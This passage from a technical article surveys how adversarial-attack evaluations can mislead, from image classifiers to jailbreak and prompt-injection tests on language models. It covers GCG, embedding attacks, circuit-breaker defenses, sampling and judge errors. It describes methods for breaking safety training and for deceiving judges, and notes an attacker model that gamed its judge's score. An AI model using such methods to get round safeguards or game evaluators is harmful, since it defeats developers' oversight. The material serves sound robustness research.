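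A low score in such a case suggests that a better attack exists. For one of the four defenses, which averages predictions over mixtures of the input with other images, the later attack's developers had said they could improve it further. For the defenses of Mustafa and of Zhang and Xu, the later attacks were standard components of AutoAttack and had not been adapted to either defense. The results with different values of $\kappa$ support this interpretation for Mustafa's defense, where FAB scored higher than APGD and also broke more images.

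In the fourth case, Shan and colleagues had planted weaknesses in their own network as honeypots, to attract attacks that a detector could then recognize. Zimmermann and colleagues also plant a weakness, but they use it to test the attack. They take the imperfect score as a hint that someone could still find a stronger attack on the honeypot defense.

Each of the four attacks may have missed adversarial examples, so none of the four results is clearly a false alarm. But nobody has ruled out that the test was too hard for some of the attacks.

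### A later use on a randomized defense

Zhang and colleagues used this test to get the 60 percent pass rate they reported for the original attack on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense. They reduced the model to two classes and always attacked from the first toward the second. They note that the readout bias should be set so that random search does not trivially succeed.

The guarantee is weaker for a randomized defense. The features of the planted point change from run to run, so a readout that classified it correctly during training may not do so later. Some of the failures may be on images whose planted example was unreliable. To check this, an evaluator can run $h$ on each planted point many times and skip the images for which the label changes.

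Running the stronger attack through the same test would also have helped, since a score near 1 would show that an attack could find the planted examples. Zhang and colleagues report no such score, but their diagnosis doesn't depend on it because the stronger attack broke the real defense.

### The nearest adversarial example, with proof

Planting adversarial examples in a modified copy of the model tests whether an attack can find them. For very small networks, a verification program can find the exact answer for the original model, which can then be compared with the attack's result.

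*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a distance $\delta$ of a given image or proves that none exists. The search for the true minimum distance starts with zero as the lower limit and the distance of an adversarial example from the Carlini-Wagner attack as the upper limit. Reluplex then tests the midpoint, which becomes the new upper limit if it finds an example and the new lower limit if it proves there is none. This repeats until the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

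The network had three layers with 24 hidden units each and classified 97 percent of MNIST digits correctly. The team took ten images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per setting. Many searches timed out, and the table gives average distances for only the completed ones.

| Network and norm | Completed searches | Carlini-Wagner attack | True minimum | Average improvement |
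|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The third row is too uncertain to interpret because it covers only six completed searches.

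The gap under the $\ell_\infty$ norm averaged about 12 percent, but in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30 or 40 percent closer than the attack's result. These large gaps tended to occur together. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, for example, the true minimum was between 21 and 47 percent below the attack's result, depending on the target digit. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum.

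The attack converged to the nearest adversarial example if the team first moved the image a small step toward it. Starting with random steps did not help significantly. An evaluator who ran the restart check on these images could therefore have seen little change and concluded that the search was reliable, although much closer adversarial examples existed.

The same method can test a defense. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, though it lowered the distance in 7 of them, by 12.8 percent on average. The attack's average gap was about 12 percent on both networks, so adversarial training made adversarial examples more distant without making them harder for the attack to find. This is better evidence against gradient masking than any comparison of attacks can give, but it covers only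 one tiny network and ten images.

### Exact robust accuracy

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) made exact verification fast enough to compute the true robust accuracy of some networks on the whole MNIST test set. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

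The only difficult part is the ReLU, $w = \max(v, 0)$. Suppose the input $v$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$. With a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1, the constraints

$$w \geq v, \qquad w \geq 0, \qquad w \leq u\,a, \qquad w \leq v - l(1 - a)$$

describe the ReLU exactly. If $a = 1$, the first and last constraints force $w = v$. If $a = 0$, the second and third force $w = 0$. The solver then looks for an image within the budget for which some wrong class outscores the right one. If it finds one, the image is not robust. If it shows that the constraints have no solution, the image is robust.

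In the worst case, the solver would have to try both values of $a$ for every ReLU, which is infeasible for thousands of units. But small changes to the image can't switch most of them on or off. For one convolutional network with 4,804 units and a budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues could fix all but an average of 121 units in advance, and the solver took 3.5 seconds on a typical image.

The table shows the five cases with an exact answer for every test image. "Certified" means training minimized a provable upper bound on the loss. The middle columns give percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out images the model misclassified without an attack.

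| Training | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Misclassified without attack | Misclassified under PGD | True worst case | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43% |

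At a budget of 0.1, PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 0.4, it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points and missed adversarial examples for 43 percent of the correctly classified but vulnerable images. These networks had no component designed to obstruct an attack, so a gap this large can occur without a defense that deliberately or accidentally hides its gradients. The figures apply to one version of PGD, and a stronger attack would probably miss fewer examples. The networks also differ between rows, since the team trained each one for its own budget.

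Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the perturbation budget, where it mostly failed. This is probably because an image with a very close adversarial example usually has many others within the budget, so more starting points lead to one of them.

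An attack can be within 12 percent of the optimum on average and still miss many adversarial examples. If it overestimates every distance by 12 percent, at a budget of 0.1 it fails on images whose nearest adversarial example is between about 0.09 and 0.1 away. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how many images fall in that range. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that as many of its nearest adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget, which would make it appear robust under PGD. The binarization test plants its adversarial examples at exactly this distance, where PGD is weakest.

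Exact verification has so far worked only on small networks or on networks trained to be easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image, which left some images unresolved. For one adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the certified one, the solver averaged 136 seconds per image and placed the true error at a budget of 0.1 between 4.21 and 7.21 percent. PGD found an error of 4.10 percent. Their largest network had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 8/255, the solver found an error of at least 77.29 percent, compared with 76.52 percent under PGD. However, this network misclassified 72.93 percent of images even without an attack, and an accurate, state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 model would be much harder to verify.

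An evaluator can still use small verified networks to benchmark attacks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues wanted to publish their provably nearest adversarial examples for this purpose. A new attack that misses many adversarial examples on a small network is unlikely to do better on a large one. Good results on a small network are less informative, because the larger model may contain obstacles to the attack that the small one lacks.

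### AttackBench: the best known result as a yardstick

For networks too large to verify, the best available reference is the closest adversarial example that any attack has found. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used this reference to compare 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The models included undefended, adversarially trained and certified ones, and one known to obfuscate its gradients.

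Each attack had a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 steps of PGD. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts these passes and keeps the best adversarial example found, so an attack is not penalized for returning a worse final point. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, the benchmark also searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

Let $\rho$ be the model's clean accuracy and $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ its accuracy under attack $a$ at budget $\epsilon$. The area under the accuracy curve is

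$$A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon,$$

and a smaller area means a stronger attack. The reference attack, written $a^*$, takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The limit $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which accuracy under $a^*$ reaches zero. The score, which Cinà and colleagues call local optimality, is

$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}.$$

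An attack's score on a model is 1 if it matches the best known distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial examples up to $\epsilon_0$. The global score is the average over the models.

For example, if four correctly classified images have best known distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then $\epsilon_0 = 4$ and the area for $a^*$ is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that needs distances of 1, 3, 3 and 6 has an area of 2.75, because distances above 4 count as 4. Its score is $(4 - 2.75)/(4 - 2.5) = 0.83$.

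The score depends heavily on the most robust image in the test set. If we add a fifth image on which both need a distance of 30, the limit $\epsilon_0$ rises to 30, and the areas become 8 and 8.6. The score rises to $(30 - 8.6)/(30 - 8) = 0.97$, although the attack is no better on the first four images. An attack can therefore score high despite substantial misses at the budgets people usually care about. Even FGSM scored 62.9 percent on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

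The best attacks in that category were the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD, with 97.6 and 97.5 percent. No attack reached 100 percent under any norm, which supports the advice to combine several attacks. Nearly all the leading attacks made the step size independent of the gradient's length, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size.

The same attack often performed very differently in different software libraries. Under the $\ell_1$ norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 percent in its original version but about 26 percent in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the benchmark's allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The ART version might still succeed if it were allowed more passes.

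On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1 percent under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the AdvLib library's version scored 97 percent. Cinà and colleagues observe that the default loss is cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. The loss alone probably doesn't explain the 58-point gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10, and most of the ImageNet models were adversarially trained, where the two losses usually differ by only a few points.

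Several implementations also failed the unbounded check. Foolbox's implementation of the BB attack succeeded on only 42.9 percent of images, and ART's implementation of DeepFool on 84.9 percent under the $\ell_2$ norm. Other implementations crashed, for example when a batch contained an image with an unexpected label. Users notice a crash, so an implementation that runs normally but returns poor adversarial examples is more dangerous. An evaluator who uses a library's defaults can easily end up with one.

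The reference attack is only as good as the attacks it combines. AttackBench includes no gradient-free attacks, so if a model's gradients are useless, all 102 implementations may miss the same adversarial examples, and the best of them will score close to 100 percent anyway. Even with good gradients, the best known distance may be well above the true minimum, as it was for many images on the small MNIST network. A high score therefore means no other gradient attack in the collection did much better on the tested models.

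## Applying the checks to language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators test this training by attacking the models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an output that the developer prohibits. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email. As with an image classifier, a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was too weak, and most of the checks still apply in some form. But an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, text has no natural perturbation budget, and the evaluator has to interpret the model's answer to know whether the attack worked.

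### Swapping tokens instead of shifting pixels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 0.001, but can only replace a token with a different token. Gradient attacks on text therefore estimate what a swap would do. Let $E_u$ be the embedding of the current token, $E_v$ that of its replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The swap changes the loss by roughly

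$$(E_v - E_u) \cdot g.$$

These attacks usually minimize their loss, so the swap with the most negative estimate looks best. A single backward pass gives the estimate for every possible swap. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses the same estimate for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model.

The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's. Suppose each embedding is a single number $e$, the loss is $(e-1)^2$, and the current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 0.4, the estimated loss is 0.2 and the true loss is 0.36, so the swap helps. For a token at 3, the estimated loss is −5, but the true loss is 4. This token ranks first even though choosing it would quadruple the loss. PGD could take a shorter step in the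 same direction, but a token swap can't if no token has an embedding there.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack from 2023, works around this by using the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then computes the true loss for a sample of them and keeps the best. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that GCG needs large samples to make up for the inaccurate estimates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a predicted one, which can work because the attack still chooses each swap by its true loss.

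A zero gradient stops PGD completely, but GCG would only lose its ranking of candidate token swaps. It could still test arbitrary swaps, so it would become a slow random search. To check whether the gradient helps, an evaluator can rerun GCG with randomly chosen shortlists of the same size. If the results are equally good, the gradient isn't helping.

The stationarity gap has no direct counterpart for language models because it assumes the attacker can make small changes in any direction. The nearest equivalent is a text where swapping any single token fails to lower the loss. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, checking every swap takes about a million evaluations, and changing two tokens at once might still lower the loss.

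### The 2023 known-answer test

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how weak the text attacks of the time were. They first ran two white-box attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on language models. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the model produced a given toxic phrase. In the easier of two settings, ARCA succeeded in 84 percent of cases on GPT-2, an older model without safety training. On Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in 8 percent of cases and GBDA in 1 percent. The low rates on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak.

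The team used GPT-2 and harmless target words to build test cases with a known solution, following the idea behind the binarization test.

1. They took a passage from Wikipedia as the fixed end of a prompt.
2. They put many different token sequences in front of it and recorded what the model wrote next. If there were too many sequences to try them all, they sampled a million.
3. They chose the rarest output as the target. At least one sequence was then certain to produce it.
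4. They ran each attack on the same search space and counted a success if it found any sequence that produced the target.

The test cases are built so that brute force solves all of them. The table shows the percentage that each attack solved. In the last three rows, the attacks could use more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1 | 3.1 |
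| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

The team fixed the probability of the target output at one in a million. If this means that one random sequence in a million produces the target, a new random search of a million sequences would solve $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or 63 percent, of the cases. ARCA may have evaluated far fewer sequences, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that finding the solutions was feasible.

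If attacks fail on GPT-2 when a solution certainly exists, their failure on Vicuna is weak evidence that Vicuna is robust. The test did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues only conjectured that better text attacks would break such models. Part of their evidence was that attacks on the image inputs of four vision-language models, where PGD could work as usual, succeeded every time.

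Their conjecture has since held up on many models. GCG and attacks that use a second language model to write the text now break models and defenses that earlier attacks could not. These results come from other models and tasks, though, so they don't show what share of the 2023 test cases a current attack would solve.

### Success against search effort

An evaluator can still plot success against the number of queries or optimization steps. If success is rising when the attack stops, the attack hasn't converged. A flat curve is weaker evidence of convergence than it is for images.

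In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. One of the new attacks was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how they did. It could use 800 queries, but its success rate mostly leveled off after 100 to 200.

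The search attack succeeded in 20 of 29 prompt-injection scenarios (69 percent). Human participants in a competition found a working injection for all 29. The search therefore missed a solution in nine scenarios, and a plateau after 200 queries would have been weak evidence that those systems were robust.

Restarts seem to matter more for attacks on language models than for PGD on adversarially trained image networks. Nasr and colleagues ran their search attack only once per scenario, but they report high variance between runs and expect that several independent runs would help significantly. Cardoso and colleagues similarly found that, in their harmless setting, texts optimized in parallel with GCG often ended with drastically different losses.

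An attack can also make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector. The model's early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them into a successful attack. An evaluator who had doubled the length of a short run might have seen no change and stopped.

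### Longer inputs and embedding attacks

For text, the closest thing to a perturbation budget is the number of tokens the attacker controls. If the attacker can use at most $n$ tokens, every attack allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one, as with images, so the success rate should not fall as $n$ grows. The success rates for ARCA and GBDA rise with $n$, as expected. If the attacker must use exactly $n$ tokens, the success rate can fall as $n$ grows, because adding even a meaningless token can change the model's answer.

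The check with an unlimited budget can't be applied to language models in its original form. With images, the attacker can always succeed by submitting a picture of another class, but success isn't guaranteed with text. For example, some defenses make an AI agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Nasr and colleagues left these defenses out of their tests because an injection of any length was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

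Embedding attacks offer a partial replacement. The attacker changes the embeddings directly by gradient descent. Every token sequence corresponds to one point in the space of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any point has all the options of a token attacker and many more. The success rate of a perfect embedding attack is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of a token attack of the same length. The limit is loose, because most points don't correspond to any text. But if a token attack succeeds where an embedding attack on the same positions fails, the embedding attack is faulty.

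An unrestricted embedding attack should succeed almost every time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) used this as a sanity check on circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful answers. The original evaluation had reported success rates of 15.7 and 9.6 percent for embedding attacks on two models. Three simple changes to the attack raised both figures to 100 percent. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, and the new evaluation also generated 20 answers per request. The paper acknowledges that the attack is unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, whose users can submit only text.

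Changing the settings of an embedding attack can reverse which of two defenses looks stronger. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) tried six settings. One succeeded 20 percent of the time against a defense called RepBend and 2 percent against circuit breakers, while another succeeded 2 percent of the time against RepBend and 12 percent against circuit breakers. No setting succeeded more than 2 percent of the time against the paper's own defense. That is limited evidence of robustness, because a better-tuned attack had already succeeded 100 percent of the time against circuit breakers, so the two settings that reversed the comparison were probably weak.

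An evaluator can also restore a graded budget by limiting how many numbers in each embedding the attacker can change. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", and that successful ones barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so a limit on distance gave little control. It instead let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. If each larger set of numbers contains the smaller ones, the attacker keeps every earlier option, and success should never fall as the set grows.

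### When a gradient-free or human attacker wins

On an image classifier, a black-box attack that beats PGD suggests masked gradients, because PGD normally works well when the gradients are sound. Gradient attacks on text have been less reliable. ARCA failed most of its test cases on GPT-2, which had no defense. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. But they ran GCG, a gradient attack, on only one defense, where it succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for their reinforcement-learning attack. Their judgment therefore rests mostly on general experience.

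The undefended model is the natural control. Suppose GCG breaks 30 percent of cases on a defended model and a gradient-free search breaks 80 percent. If they break 35 and 85 percent on the undefended model, the gap comes from GCG itself. If both break 85 percent there, the defense is probably obstructing GCG.

The two attacks must also be allowed the same inputs. GCG typically optimizes about 20 tokens, while people and language models can write whole paragraphs. A successful paragraph proves that the system is vulnerable, but it doesn't necessarily show that GCG failed to converge, because the paragraph may be outside the set of inputs GCG searched.

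Circuit breakers are a useful case because researchers have tested them with several kinds of attack. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that GCG succeeded on 11 percent of requests against a protected Llama 3 model, even when they sampled 50 answers per request. Nasr and colleagues reached 100 percent against the same type of defense with reinforcement learning. An embedding attack in a third study also reached 100 percent, and it used gradients as GCG does, so the gradients can't be useless. GCG's low success rate more likely comes from the difficulty of turning gradients into good token swaps, from its loss, or from its short suffix. The three studies used different setups, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

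Comparisons with people are harder to interpret. The competition had more than 500 participants and counted a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search attack had one run. If each of 200 people independently has a 2 percent chance, the group succeeds with probability $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or 98 percent. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The competition supports using human attackers as a check, but it's weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats the search.

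The share of successful submissions is an even worse measure of robustness. With PromptGuard, a filter that screens inputs for injections, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 9.3 percent without it. The filter should only be able to block attacks, so it is unlikely to have made the system more vulnerable. Participants submitted different texts in the two conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about the safety of AI systems rest on such apples-to-oranges comparisons.

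Fixed attacks also need a control run against the undefended model. On GPT-5 Mini without any defense, a standard injection template succeeded in 0 percent of cases, while the search attack succeeded in 75 percent. Testing a new defense on that model with the template alone would have shown perfect robustness even if the defense did nothing.

### How single answers create a false plateau

A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Many evaluations generate only one answer at the end of the attack, always choosing the most likely token. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from 0.1 to 1.5 percent during an attack, answers generated this way may remain refusals throughout. With 50 sampled answers, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 5 to 53 percent.

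Beyer and colleagues measured this effect on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the percentage of requests for which GCG succeeded after 5 and 250 steps, when they scored either one answer or the worst of 50.

| Model | 1 answer, 5 steps | 1 answer, 250 steps | 50 answers, 5 steps | 50 answers, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 | 20 | 44 | 87 |
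| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 37 | 46 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 0 | 4 | 4 | 52 |

On Llama 2, the single-answer score hardly changes over 245 more steps, so an evaluator would conclude that those steps had achieved almost nothing. With 50 answers, success rises from 4 to 52 percent over the same steps. The number of answers also changes the ranking of models. After 250 steps, Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less robust with 50.

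Sampling can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 gave at least one harmful answer in 50 samples for 46 percent of requests. The score after five steps of GCG was the same, so those steps may have contributed nothing. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the attack's success rate with the rate without an attack, using the same number of sampled answers for both.

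Some attacks generate a new answer at every step, so their success can rise with the number of steps even if the prompt never improves. To separate the two effects, Beyer and colleagues scored the prompt from each step using the same number of answers. Of the five attacks they tested, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, one other consistently improved the prompt. For the other three, a curve of success against steps mostly reflects the number of answers generated.

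### Errors by the judge

An image classifier's error is easy to recognize, because the label is either right or wrong. For jailbreaks, another language model usually decides whether an answer is harmful. (Prompt injections are often easier to score, since software can check whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, but Nasr and colleagues found errors there too and had people review disputed cases.)

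If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ answers is

$$1 - (1-f)^K.$$

With $f = 0.01$, this is about 40 percent for 50 answers and almost 100 percent for 10,000. With enough sampling, even a completely robust model would appear to fail. The 50-answer figures above could be affected by this error, which Beyer and colleagues examined separately using human labels.

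Missed harmful answers produce the opposite error, a plateau that is too low. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95 of 100 requests, but the judge always misses 30 of those successes because of the style of the answers. Measured success then levels off at 65 percent, however long the attack runs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of answers could raise a judge's rate of missed harmful answers by as much as 0.24. When answers were deliberately altered to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe.

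*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest check against human ratings here, collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five attacks. Four automatic judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

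The coin-flip description is too strong as a general verdict on judges. People labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Plain refusals, which most judges recognize easily, were mostly left out, so accuracy on all answers would probably be much higher. The selection also means that the study can't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed. It is good evidence about false alarms among apparent successes. By the study's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

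The same selection affects a second finding, that the harmfulness of the labeled answers stayed flat as the attacks progressed. An attack could turn many refusals into harmful answers and still produce this result, because the sample excluded refusals. Beyer and colleagues observed this pattern with GCG, where refusals became rarer but the answers that complied became no more harmful. Flat harmfulness among flagged answers is therefore not evidence that an attack has converged or failed.

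Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. People need to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers at several points along the curve, because the judge's error rates may change as the attack changes the answers. Human labels matter most when the attack optimizes the judge's score directly. In one of the reinforcement-learning runs by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to earn high scores through repetition alone, which revealed nothing about the defense. The team therefore checked all its reported attacks by hand.
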